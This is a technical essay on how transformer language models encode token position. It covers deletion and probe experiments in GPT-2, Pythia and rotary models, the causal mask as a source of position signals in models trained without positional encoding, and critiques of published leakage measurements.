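The test prompt is a BOS token followed by 128 random tokens and then the same 128 tokens repeated. A model can't predict the first block, but it can predict the second by copying. Copying ability is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. The table gives the percentage of this difference that each deletion removes, followed by the increase in loss on natural text, in nats.

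| Model | Top two position directions | Two largest coordinates | Random plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 31.3%, +0.4 | 57.5%, +4.2 | 0.2%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.3%, +0.1 | 71.2%, +5.1 | 1.3%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.0%, +0.0 | −19.0%, +1.8 | 0.1%, +0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 32.1%, +4.2 | 35.4%, +2.4 | 3.0%, +0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 87.9%, +6.5 | 83.5%, +6.9 | 0.2%, +0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 68.1%, +9.3 | 36.5%, +8.4 | 0.2%, +0.0 |

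In the two largest Pythias, copying fails along with everything else, so its failure doesn't show that copying in particular depends heavily on position. A rise in loss of 6.5 nats divides the probability of the correct next token by about 670 on average, and a rise of 9.3 nats divides it by about 11,000. A model in that state can barely process text. The copying score hides most of this general damage because the first block was unpredictable to begin with, so its loss rises by only 1.9 nats in Pythia-2.8B and 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B.

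The low figures for GPT-2 are also weak evidence that copying does not need position. Two directions cannot capture all of GPT-2's positional helix, so much of the signal remains after they are removed. Even without that signal, the causal mask provides information about local order.

Position 0 is the most likely explanation for the damage in Pythia. The formula in Wang's appendix includes the BOS column, and the appendix doesn't describe a run without it. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, Ruscio and colleagues found that the activation at position 0 is about 14 times as long as a typical one. If the same held in Pythia and a typical activation had length 1, the vector at position 0 would lie at least 13 units from the mean of the others. It would then contribute at least 168 to the sum of squared distances that PCA divides among its directions. The other 127 positions together would contribute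 at most 127, probably spread over several directions. The strongest "position direction" would therefore mostly separate the first token from the rest.

There is evidence that Pythia models have such a token. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the largest coordinate value in a 410-million-parameter Pythia was 17,536, at the first token after layer 8, compared with 378 in a version with a gate added to its attention layers. Random tokens would not remove the effect, since *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that the first position triggers extreme activations in nearly every model tested, whatever token occupies it.

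Wang's comparisons support this. Deleting the two coordinates with the largest typical size damages Pythia-2.8B about as much as deleting the position directions. In all three Pythias, the plane chosen from the weights makes nearly the same angle with the position plane as with the plane of the largest coordinates. The cosines between the closest directions in each pair of planes are 0.65 and 0.59 in Pythia-160m, 0.24 and 0.21 in Pythia-2.8B, and 0.80 and 0.84 in Pythia-6.9B, but 0.41 and 0.08 in GPT-2 small. Similar angles would be expected if the position plane and the plane of the largest coordinates both contained the direction of the outsized first token, though they don't prove that the planes share a direction.

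Dong and colleagues removed the position average, measured relative to the overall mean, from the value vectors that attention takes from the first four or so tokens. In Llama 3 8B, this raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, from 6.74 to over 1,000, an increase in loss of at least 5 nats. Doing the same to tokens 32 to 256 did no harm. For the first tokens, also removing the overall mean, or deleting the values entirely, raised perplexity only to about 17. Many heads direct a large share of their attention to the first tokens, and the model has learned to handle the unusual vectors there. Removing only the position average replaces those vectors with something close to an average vector, which probably adds a large unwanted contribution to every later token.

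The deletion test therefore supports only the claim that the two largest Pythias cannot function without the plane that the position estimate picks out. It does not show that copying reads a token's position from that plane. It would help to rerun the test with the directions computed without the BOS column, and again with the directions deleted at every position except 0. Both reruns would take little compute.

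### A probe for the index of a word

A probe can find some position signals that averages miss, because the researcher can choose the label. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda looked for a signal that gives the index of the current word. Such a signal would help an attention head find the previous word, which isn't a fixed number of tokens back because a word can be one token or several.

Each prompt starts with the same prefix of about 19 tokens, a sentence about the Declaration of Independence followed by a newline and "When". Seven random lowercase English words follow, each one to three tokens long. Nanda trained a logistic regression on 10,000 examples to predict a word's position among the seven from GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 3, taken at the word's last token. The validation set had 2,560 examples for each position and used words absent from the training prompts.

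The probe worked best on the early words and much less well on the later ones. Nanda suggests that the model counts from a nearby anchor, such as a full stop or newline, and that the count becomes less precise as it grows. The write-up gives no overall accuracy.

The main confound, as Nanda points out, is absolute position. The three word lengths are equally likely, so word $k$ ends on average $2k$ tokens after the prefix. Given the distribution of these end points, a guesser that knew only the absolute position and always picked the most likely word would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. GPT-2 receives absolute position at its input, so 50% probe accuracy would not be evidence of word counting.

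Nanda's plot partly gets around this by showing the probe's guesses separately for each absolute position. Among tokens at the same position, the guesses still lean towards the correct word. But if the last token of a word begins with a space, the word is only one token long, which makes a later word index more likely at a fixed position. The probe could combine this cue with absolute position and beat 55% without any count of words. Nanda also did not test whether the model uses the probe's directions, and tried only one layer and one prefix.

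A balanced version would remove both cues. Nanda proposes comparing, for example, the third and fourth words at absolute position 25. With equal numbers of each, any guess based on position alone would be right half the time. Making the final words the same length would remove the cue from the space.

*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) describes a more careful probe of a similar kind. Its prompts list 20 objects, each in a lettered box, and the probe predicts an item's place in the list from the residual stream at the letter, halfway up three 30-layer models. Chance is 5%. Each of eight repeats draws 1,000 new prompts for training and another 1,000 for testing. A control probe predicts the object in the box instead, which it can't do from position because the objects are in random order. But the design isn't balanced. Every item has the same sentence form, so its place in the list and its distance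 from the start of the prompt increase together.

### Controls for a position probe

Probe accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that, in a language model with rotary attention, a probe on the residual stream sorted tokens into 16 ranges of position with 37.2% accuracy, where chance is 6.25%. From a compressed vector inside the attention layer, the accuracy was 21.7%. Neither source gives a very precise position, so the ratio of the two accuracies, 58%, makes the compressed vector look like a better record of position than it is. The paper advises readers to rely on the absolute accuracies.

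Chance is the right baseline only if the classes are equally common. Texts of different lengths contain more early positions than late ones, so a probe can score above chance by guessing early positions. The simplest remedy is to cut all texts to the same length. For a label such as word index, the classes also have to be equally common within each absolute position.

Shuffling the position labels and refitting the probe shows how much accuracy comes from chance patterns in a finite sample. Ruscio and colleagues used a version of this to test whether attention scores depend on absolute position, comparing the result for each head with 500 random permutations. Testing on random tokens can detect a real association between words and positions, which shuffling misses because it breaks that association along with everything else. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*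 (2026) repeats its whole analysis on random tokens because patterns in language could otherwise be mistaken for effects of the architecture. The main findings held, though the effect on the model's predictions was less consistent than on real text. However, a component that counts from newlines or full stops may do little when the input is random, so a probe should succeed on both kinds of input before anyone concludes that it has found a general position signal.

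The probe must also be tested on texts that were not used in training. Neighbouring tokens have similar positions and share a context, so a probe trained on some tokens of a text can use the passage's content to predict the positions of held-out tokens in the same text. If every training prompt began the same way, it is worth varying the prefix too.

Testing whether the model uses the signal still requires an intervention, with its own controls. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) studied models that read an image as a grid of patches. It removed 20 position features from the residual stream at the third of twelve blocks, then fitted a new probe at every later block. In one model, accuracy at identifying a patch's exact place among 196 fell from 100% to 21.5% at the point of removal and never recovered, so later layers did not rebuild the signal. Removing 20 random features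 left accuracy at 100%. Some position information survived the removal of the position features, since 21.5% is more than 40 times chance.

Deleting random features or directions can be too weak a control. A random plane in Pythia-6.9B spans 2 of 4,096 dimensions and usually contains very little of the activation's length, while a direction found by PCA may contain much of it. Deleting another plane that carries as much of the variance is a fairer comparison, and Wang's table shows how much the choice of control can change the conclusion. Experiments should report the loss on natural text alongside any measure of a specific ability, and should leave position 0 intact unless it is the subject of the test.

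Deleting a direction can also leave most of the effect of position intact. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the single direction that best predicts position in Llama-3.2-1B, the dependence of attention scores on absolute position fell by only 3%.

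## How attention creates position information when none is added

Rotary models add no position vector to the residual stream, so some component inside the network must write any position information a probe finds there. The clearest test case is a model with no positional encoding, neither a table of position vectors like GPT-2's nor a rotation inside attention. In such a model, only the causal mask makes the computation differ between positions.

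### Models trained without positional encoding

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models with no positional encoding and compared them with models that used one of three standard schemes. Two of these were learned embeddings, as in GPT-2, and sinusoidal embeddings, which are fixed vectors of sines and cosines added at the input. The third, ALiBi, adds nothing to the stream but lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens.

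The table gives perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. The causal models trained on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, have 247 million parameters, and those trained on the Pile, a large mixed corpus, have 1.3 billion. The masked model reads the whole text at once, as BERT does, and fills in missing words.

| Positional encoding | Causal, WikiText-103 | Causal, the Pile | Masked, the Pile |
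|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.97 | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned | 20.42 | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal | 20.16 | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 12.51 | 4.00 |

The causal models do nearly as well without positional encoding as with learned embeddings. They trail ALiBi by more, though on the Pile that gap narrows from 2.21 at 125 million parameters to 0.59 at 1.3 billion. The masked model fails completely without positional encoding. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the causal mask explains the difference. Under this mask, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the number of tokens it can attend to gives its position, and attention could encode that number.

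To look for position information, they trained a separate probe on the output of each layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter models. Each probe was a two-layer ReLU network that classified each token into one of 1,024 positions, and its error was the average distance between the predicted and true positions. Always guessing the middle position would give an error of about 256.

At the bottom of the model without positional encoding, the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers it could predict token positions, with smaller errors than in the ALiBi model, and by the middle layers it did about as well as in the model with learned embeddings. Haviv and colleagues plot these errors but do not list them. Predictions were most accurate near the start of the text and less precise further in. In the final layers all the models lost much of their position information, as GPT-2 does.

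Haviv and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the position information that the probe finds. They picked a random token, shuffled the words before it, and saw the average loss on that token rise from about 4 to about 11. They conclude that the model uses its position information, but the result supports a weaker claim, that the model depends on word order. Shuffling breaks up every phrase, so a model that tracked only which words were neighbours would also do badly.

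### Why the mask alone is not enough

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that a causal transformer without positional encoding has identical outputs at every position when all the input tokens are the same. Each head gives equal weight to all the tokens within reach, and the average of identical vectors is that same vector, however many there are. Normalisation and MLPs also treat all positions alike. The causal mask changes how many tokens each position averages over, but this number affects the output only if the tokens differ.

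The input tokens can differ because the input starts with a special token or because the text is varied. Rotary models usually have both, as well as the causal mask.

### The first token's share of attention

Imagine a head that scores the BOS token at $b$ and every other token at 0, whatever the query. At position $i$ there are $i$ other tokens, and each adds $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator of the softmax. The weight on BOS is therefore

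$$a_i = \frac{e^b}{e^b + i}.$$

If the value matrix responds only to BOS, the head adds $a_i u$ to the stream, where $u$ is a fixed vector. The direction is the same at every position and only the amount changes. With $e^b = 10$:

| Position $i$ | Weight on BOS | Drop in weight at the next position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

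The signal separates early positions well but barely separates late ones. A larger $b$ helps a head separate later positions, because the drop at position $i$ is greatest when $e^b$ is about $i$. Even then the drop is only about $1/(4i)$, or 0.00025 at position 1,000. Several heads with different values of $b$ could each cover a different range of positions.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) uses the case $b = 0$, where the weight is $1/(i+1)$, to prove that one layer can recover absolute position. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (Hayakawa and Sato, 2024) uses the general form in a network that recognises correctly nested brackets. Both proofs set the network weights by hand, so they show that a transformer can represent position this way, but not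 whether training leads to it.

A special start token helps attention create position information but is not essential. Hayakawa and Sato prove that one transformer block can produce a signal that is 1 at the first token and 0 everywhere else, provided that the first two tokens differ and that the embeddings are distinct and equally long in some subspace. An average of equally long vectors is shorter than each of them unless they are all identical. The average at the first token includes only that token's vector, so it keeps its full length, while every later average includes at least two different vectors and is therefore shorter.

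### Averages that get shorter

The same shortening continues along the whole text. Take a head that spreads its attention evenly, so that its output at position $i$ is the running average of $i+1$ value vectors:

$$\bar v_i = \frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{k=0}^{i} v_k.$$

If the value vectors are independent, with mean zero and variance $s^2$ in each coordinate, then each coordinate of their average over positions 0 to $i$ has variance $s^2/(i+1)$. The typical length of the average therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{i+1}$, to about a third of its position-0 value at position 9 and a tenth at position 99.

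Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) derived this for an untrained transformer of width $d$ in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*. Their theorem assumes that the inputs are independent random vectors, that all weight entries are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and that $\sigma$ is small enough to keep attention nearly even. The first attention layer's output at position $i$ then has variance $d^2\sigma^4/(i+1)$ in every coordinate. With 768 dimensions, 12 heads and $\sigma = 0.02$, the softmax inputs have a variance of only 0.0079, so attention is close to even.

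Chi and colleagues tested whether the information is accessible by freezing a 12-layer model with random weights and feeding it random vectors in place of words. They then trained a two-layer ReLU probe to predict a token's position among 512. The probe's average error was lower than the 128 that comes from always guessing the middle. Its predictions improved with the number of layers below it, so the signal arises without training the model or giving it real text.

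The formula also explains why late positions are hard to tell apart. A reader with only the length of the average would have to estimate a variance from at most 768 coordinates, with a typical error of about 5%. Because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of tokens, the estimate of position is also off by about 5%, which is one token at position 20 and 25 tokens at position 500. In a masked model, every token averages over the entire text, so the variance is the same at every position. This fits the failure that Haviv and colleagues saw.

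LayerNorm complicates the picture, because it removes differences in length. Some information survives in the relative sizes of the coordinates. Let $c_j$ be the variance that the random weights give coordinate $j$ of the attention output when it covers a single token. After the layer adds this output to the input and LayerNorm rescales the sum, the variance of the coordinate is

$$\frac{(i+1)\sigma^2 + c_j}{(i+1)\sigma^2 + d^2\sigma^4}.$$

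Early in the text, the attention output dominates the sum, and the weights determine how much the variance differs between coordinates. Later, the token's own embedding dominates and the variances become more equal. With the settings above, a coordinate whose $c_j$ is 10% greater than the average $d^2\sigma^4$ has a variance of 1.10 at position 0 and 1.03 at position 511. This difference is small, so a probe has to combine many coordinates to detect it.

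Neither assumption holds in a working model, because words in real text repeat and training changes the weights. Chi and colleagues therefore trained a model without positional encoding on web text. In its lowest layer, attention was still nearly even and the variance fell with position much as the theorem predicts, but higher layers departed from the prediction.

### Averages that resemble their neighbours

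Running averages at nearby positions are built from nearly the same tokens. Take two averages that cover $m$ and $n$ tokens, with $m < n$. They have the first $m$ value vectors in common. Under the same assumptions of independence and zero mean, their expected dot product is proportional to $1/n$, whatever $m$ is. Their lengths are proportional to $1/\sqrt m$ and $1/\sqrt n$, so in high dimensions the cosine is close to

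$$\frac{1/n}{(1/\sqrt m)(1/\sqrt n)} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}.$$

Averages over 10 and 11 tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and averages over 10 and 20 tokens have one of 0.71. The similarity depends only on the ratio of the two token counts, so averages over 500 and 1,000 tokens also have a similarity of 0.71, and averages over 500 and 501 tokens are almost identical.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, proposed this similarity as a store of position information and measured it in small transformers. For each token, their score is the share of pairs of tokens up to that point in which the nearer one has the more similar vector. Random vectors score about 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. They trained six-layer models on four tasks with strings of digits, such as adding two numbers or reversing a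 sequence, and applied a version of the score to the lengths of the vectors as well. These are the averages over the four tasks:

| Trained models | Embeddings | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order by similarity | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Order by length | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

One attention layer is enough to create the pattern. In untrained models, the similarity score rises from about 0.5 at the embeddings to at least 0.97 in every later layer. In trained models, vector length is a better guide to position than similarity in layer 1, which agrees with what Chi and colleagues found in their lowest layer, but similarity is the better guide in later layers. The inputs were at most about 22 tokens long, so these scores are weak evidence about texts of a thousand tokens, where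 the cosines between neighbours differ far less.

The pattern depends on attention being spread out. When Zuo and colleagues drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.02, the score after layer 1 was only 0.55. Under Chi and colleagues' formula, the variance of the attention scores grows with the fourth power of this standard deviation, so a tenfold increase would make the variance 10,000 times larger. A softmax over such scores puts most of its weight on a few tokens, so the output is no longer a running average.

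Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, derived how this affects attention in the next layer. They considered a transformer with no trained weights and no MLP, in which a token's vector serves as its own query, key and value, and fed it independent vectors of length 1. In the second layer, the score between a query and an earlier key rises steadily as the key gets closer. For the tenth token, the formula gives a score of 0.07 with the first token, 0.11 with the ninth and 1 with itself. As with $\sqrt{m/n}$, this happens because the query has the same expected dot product with every earlier token before normalisation, but the early vectors are longer, so dividing by length lowers their scores more. Normalisation thus turns the decrease in length along the sequence into greater similarity between neighbours.

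The preference for nearby keys is weak in the bare model. It was much stronger in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Kim and colleagues trained without positional encoding on 20 billion tokens, because the learned weights amplify it. Their theory does not explain why the first MLP seemed to reverse the pattern and the next LayerNorm seemed to restore it.

If a mask lets a head reach only the last $w$ tokens, averages over two windows that are $k$ tokens apart share $w - k$ tokens. Their cosine is therefore $1 - k/w$, which depends on the distance between the windows and not on their place in the text. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* proposes a mechanism of this kind for hybrid models, in which layers with local mixing alternate with full-attention layers that have no positional encoding. It cites an earlier study that found no absolute position information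 in such layers.

### What a linear probe can read

Linear probes and position averages detect the first token's share of attention directly, because the mean activation moves along $u$ as position changes. A linear probe for position can still make this signal look weak. Over 1,024 positions with $e^b = 10$, the weight $a_i$ determines the position exactly, but a straight line fitted from $a_i$ to $i$ has an $R^2$ of only about 0.27. Most positions have weights close to zero, so the line predicts similar positions for them. A linear probe trained to predict $1/(10+i)$ would fit the same activations perfectly.

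Linear methods cannot detect the shrinking average. Its mean is zero at every position, so the best linear regression predicts the same value for every token. Reading a length requires a non-linear step, such as squaring. A ReLU network can approximate the length by summing terms of the form $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$ over many directions. Haviv and colleagues and Chi and colleagues all used ReLU probes, so their results show that the information is present, but not that a later layer could read it through a linear map.

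A probe that receives only one activation cannot measure the similarity between neighbours, because that requires two vectors. Zuo and colleagues gave four-layer probes either the activation itself, its variance, or its cosine similarity with the activation at the last position, and cosine similarity gave the best predictions in almost every layer. That probe had an advantage, since only its input used the last position as a reference point. Attention also compares positions, because each score is computed from a query at one token and a key at another. A head can therefore use the similarity between neighbours to attend to recent tokens, even if no probe of a single activation finds position information.

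In untrained models, the probe on the raw activation did worst, and Zuo and colleagues take this to mean that there is no absolute position information at the start of training. Chi and colleagues, however, found position information in an untrained model with a similar probe. The results may differ because Zuo and colleagues trained their probes on the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on 0 to 4, which lowers the score of a probe that relies on particular tokens, whereas Chi and colleagues drew the training and test vectors from the same distribution.

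### Turning a magnitude into separate directions

A position signal that varies only in strength is of limited use to later attention heads. Attention scores based on it peak at one end of the text, so a head cannot single out a middle range, such as positions 10 to 20, unless different positions have different directions, as they do on GPT-2's helix.

An MLP can make the conversion with thresholds. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(a_i - c)$ is active only while $a_i$ exceeds $c$, and so only before a certain position. Three such neurons with different thresholds can combine into a bump that is zero outside one range of positions, and the MLP can add a separate vector to the stream for each bump. This gets much harder later in the text. With $e^b = 10$, positions 10 to 20 cover 0.17 of the range of $a_i$, and positions 1,000 to 1,010 cover 0.0001. A neuron needs weights about 1,700 times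 as large to respond equally strongly to the later group, which amplifies any noise in that direction by the same factor. This is consistent with the lack of oscillatory neurons in the model that Voita and colleagues trained without position embeddings.

Hayakawa and Sato use normalisation instead. Their head writes both $a_i$ and $1 - a_i$, in two separate coordinates. Scaling this pair to length 1 gives

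$$(\cos\varphi_i,\ \sin\varphi_i), \qquad \tan\varphi_i = \frac{i}{e^b}.$$

Every position now has a vector of the same length and its own angle. With $e^b = 10$, the angles at positions 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are 6, 45, 84 and 89.4 degrees. The dot product of two such vectors is $\cos(\varphi_i - \varphi_j)$, which is largest when the positions match, so a head can target any position it has an angle for. Late positions are still crowded near 90 degrees. The construction also normalises between the MLP's two linear maps, unlike most models, and assumes unlimited numerical precision.

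Once position is available as a number, the next attention layer can compute relative distance. Kazemnejad and colleagues assume that an MLP has written $t$ itself along one direction, and choose weights so that a token at position $t$ has the query $(1, -t)$ and a token at position $s$ has the key $(s, 1)$. The dot product, $s - t$, is highest for the token itself and falls by one for each step back.

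### What trained models do with it

A trained model may not use any of these constructions. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of models trained with different positional encodings on reasoning and mathematics tasks. The model without an encoding had patterns most like those of a model with T5's scheme, which learns a bonus or penalty for each range of distances. Its patterns were least like those of models with absolute or rotary encodings. This suggests that the model without an encoding mainly uses relative distance, even though it has access to absolute position.

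*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) is more sceptical, concluding that the causal mask biases a model towards early positions but does not simulate a full positional encoding. Models trained on data with strong positional biases learned biases at both ends of the sequence when they had sinusoidal or rotary encodings, but only at the beginning when they had just the causal mask. The derivations above predict much the same limit, because all of the mask's signals change quickly over the first tokens and then flatten out, leaving little to distinguish the end of a sequence from its middle.

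The smallest working example is a two-layer toy transformer that Nanda trained in *Real-Time Research Recording*. It had no positional embeddings, but it recovered the missing position information when trained to output the previous token at every step. One layer could not solve this task in general, because a first-layer head without positional information cannot detect the order of earlier tokens. A second-layer head can, because the vectors it reads depend on the tokens that came before them.

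Nanda does not say which mechanism the model learned. Attending to the earlier token with the most similar running average would work, but this gets harder later in the sequence because the similarities get closer together. At the tenth token, the current running average has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the previous token's and 0.89 with that of the token before it. At the hundredth token, the two similarities are 0.995 and 0.990.

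## Where absolute position comes from in trained rotary models

A trained rotary model has the same causal mask as a model without positional encoding, and usually a BOS token too, so its attention layers can write position into the residual stream in the same ways. It also has the rotation, which makes the sources of positional information harder to separate. Ruscio and colleagues measured how much each head's attention depends on absolute position after accounting for distance, then switched off parts of the model to find where that dependence came from.

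### Measuring the leakage

They ran Llama-3.2 (the 1B and 3B sizes), Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. For each head they sampled 4,000 pairs of a query position $i$ and an earlier or equal key position $j$, and fitted the attention scores $s_{ij}$ twice:

$$s_{ij} = f(i-j) + \varepsilon, \qquad s_{ij} = f(i-j) + a\,i + b\,j + \varepsilon.$$

The baseline function $f$ has a separate free value for every offset $i-j$ because the rotation contributes a sum of cosines. A straight line in the offset would fit this sum badly, and the regression would attribute some of the misfit to absolute position. The leakage is the gain in explained variance from the two added terms, $\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{base}}$.

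The two terms add only one free parameter. Since $a\,i + b\,j = (a+b)\,i - b\,(i-j)$, the function $f$ absorbs the second part, leaving a straight-line trend in $i$ at each offset. The mask's effects are steep over the first tokens and nearly flat afterwards, so a straight line captures only part of them, and $\Delta R^2$ is best treated as a low estimate.

The leakage averaged over heads is 0.014 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 in Qwen and 0.018 in Mistral, or less than 2% of the variance. Some heads leak far more, up to 0.05 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.11 in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral. In Llama-3.2-1B the average is about the same on random tokens as on natural text, so the leakage does not come from how documents tend to open.

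### The softmax denominator

Suppose a head's scores depend on the offset alone, as the design of RoPE intends. Its attention weights still depend on absolute position:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{e^{f(0)} + e^{f(1)} + \dots + e^{f(i)}}.$$

The denominator has one term for each token the head can attend to, so it grows with $i$, and $f$ determines how long this growth matters. The table gives the weight on the previous token for a head whose $e^{f}$ halves with each step away, and for one whose $e^{f}$ is the same at every distance. The third column is for the first head without the mask, so it attends both forwards and backwards, with $e^{f}$ halving at each step in either direction.

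| Query position | Halving, with mask | Halving, no mask | Flat, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.182 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.254 | 0.168 | 0.167 |
| 20 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.048 |

The first head's weight levels off within a few tokens, while the flat head's keeps falling. A head whose weight varies with $i$ writes different amounts into the residual stream at different positions, as happens with the falling weight on BOS in models without positional encoding.

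This effect exists only in the attention weights, because the head computes its scores before the mask applies. Ruscio and colleagues define $\Delta R^2$ on the scores and list the measurement of scores among their limitations, but their results do not fit that description. In the first layer, the queries and keys come straight from the token embeddings, so removing the mask cannot change the score of any sampled pair. The leakage should therefore stay the same, but in Mistral it falls by about half. They most likely regressed the attention weights or their logarithms.

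### What removing the mask leaves

Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask from every layer without retraining, and attributed any remaining leakage to position information in the residual stream. In separate runs, they either removed the rotation or randomly reassigned the rotation frequencies among the query and key dimensions.

| Model | Unchanged | No mask | No rotation | Shuffled frequencies |
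|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 (35%) | 0.0413 (2.9×) | 0.0388 (2.7×) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 (9%) | 0.0496 (3.2×) | 0.0370 (2.4×) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0182 | 0.0022 (12%) | 0.0391 (2.1×) | 0.0386 (2.1×) |

On these figures, the mask is the main source in all three models. Within the Llama family, the surviving share is 18% at 1 billion parameters, 35% at 3 billion and 36% at 8 billion, while total leakage hardly changes.

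The overall shares are doubtful because they conflict with the layer-by-layer shares that Ruscio and colleagues also report. The surviving share lies between 0.50 and 0.70 throughout Llama-3.2-3B and between 0.15 and 0.30 throughout Qwen, and in Mistral it climbs from about 0.5 in the first layer to almost 0.9 by layer 25. A model's overall share is a weighted average of its layers' shares, so it has to fall inside their range, but the overall shares of 35%, 9% and 12% are all below the ranges for their models.

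The breakdown by query position points the same way as the layers:

| Query position | 0–4 | 5–11 | 12–24 | 25–49 | 50–99 | 100–199 | 200–255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.296 | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| without mask | 0.114 | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.313 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| without mask | 0.161 | 0.078 | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
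| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.254 | 0.065 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| without mask | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Weighting each range by its number of positions gives surviving shares of about 73% for Llama, 63% for Mistral and 19% for Qwen. So the residual stream's share in Mistral is either an eighth or nearly two thirds, depending on which of the paper's results one uses. The paper shows much more clearly that leakage is concentrated in the first 25 tokens, and that in Llama and Mistral the mask makes a large difference only in the first five.

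The split into two sources also assumes, as Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge, that the contributions add up and that removing the mask removes one without changing the other. One reason to doubt this is that an unmasked denominator always has 256 terms, but the terms differ by position. A token near the start has few neighbours on its left, so a head that gives more weight to nearby tokens still has a smaller denominator there, as the third column of the table of weights shows. Some of the leakage attributed to the stream may come from this edge effect.

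The other reason is that the mask itself creates position information in the stream. Kim and colleagues simulated a transformer with rotary embeddings but no trained weights, and subtracted the average score at each offset to remove the effect of distance. From the second layer on, the scores still depended on absolute position, and this dependence disappeared when they removed the mask. They found the same kind of pattern after the first layer in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B, using 1,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens. It shifted scores by up to about 1, where typical scores range from −10 to 10. A shift of 1 multiplies a token's weight relative to the others by 2.7. Scores are computed before the softmax, so the same layer's softmax denominator cannot affect them, and the effect must have passed through the stream. Removing the mask from every layer therefore also removes part of the stream's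 contribution.

Ruscio and colleagues interpret the rise in leakage without rotation as a sign that rotation normally obscures position information in the queries and keys. But $\Delta R^2$ is a share of the total variance, so it can also rise because the rotation's own contribution is gone. Shuffling the frequencies gives another reason to doubt their interpretation. If queries and keys get the same shuffle, rotation still contributes only the offset between positions to the attention scores, yet leakage more than doubles. A likelier cause is damage to a network whose weights were trained for the original frequencies.

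### Why the models differ

Ruscio and colleagues attribute the differences to architecture. They argue that Qwen's NTK scaling, a way of stretching RoPE for longer texts, suppresses the stream's contribution. They also argue that the contribution builds up with depth in Mistral because its sliding-window attention limits each token to a fixed number of recent tokens. Llama, which uses standard RoPE, falls in between.

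The models' published settings do not match these labels. Qwen's configuration file for Qwen2.5-3B has no entry for RoPE scaling. A copy of the Mistral-7B-v0.3 configuration file on Hugging Face sets no sliding window. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* describes version 0.3 as version 0.2 with a larger vocabulary, and Mistral AI's *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0-2* lists the removal of sliding-window attention among the changes in version 0.2. Of the three models, only Llama-3.2-1B scales its RoPE, by a factor of 32 in a copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face.

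The missing BOS token is a more plausible reason for Qwen's small share. A Qwen text starts with its first word, so the vector at position 0 varies between texts, whereas in Llama and Mistral it is always the same.

### The trajectory of the first token

Under the causal mask, the token at position 0 can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of 1 in every head. Leaving out normalisation and the later residual additions, its update in layer $\ell$ is

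$$x_0^{(\ell+1)} = \text{MLP}_\ell\!\left(x_0^{(\ell)} + W_O^{(\ell)} W_V^{(\ell)} x_0^{(\ell)}\right).$$

At every layer, the activation at position 0 depends only on the embedding there, because no other token enters the formula. Ruscio and colleagues checked eight prompts that began with BOS and found a standard deviation of exactly zero at position 0 in every layer they measured in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral. This must hold for any causal model, so the result confirms the reasoning but doesn't show anything specific to these two.

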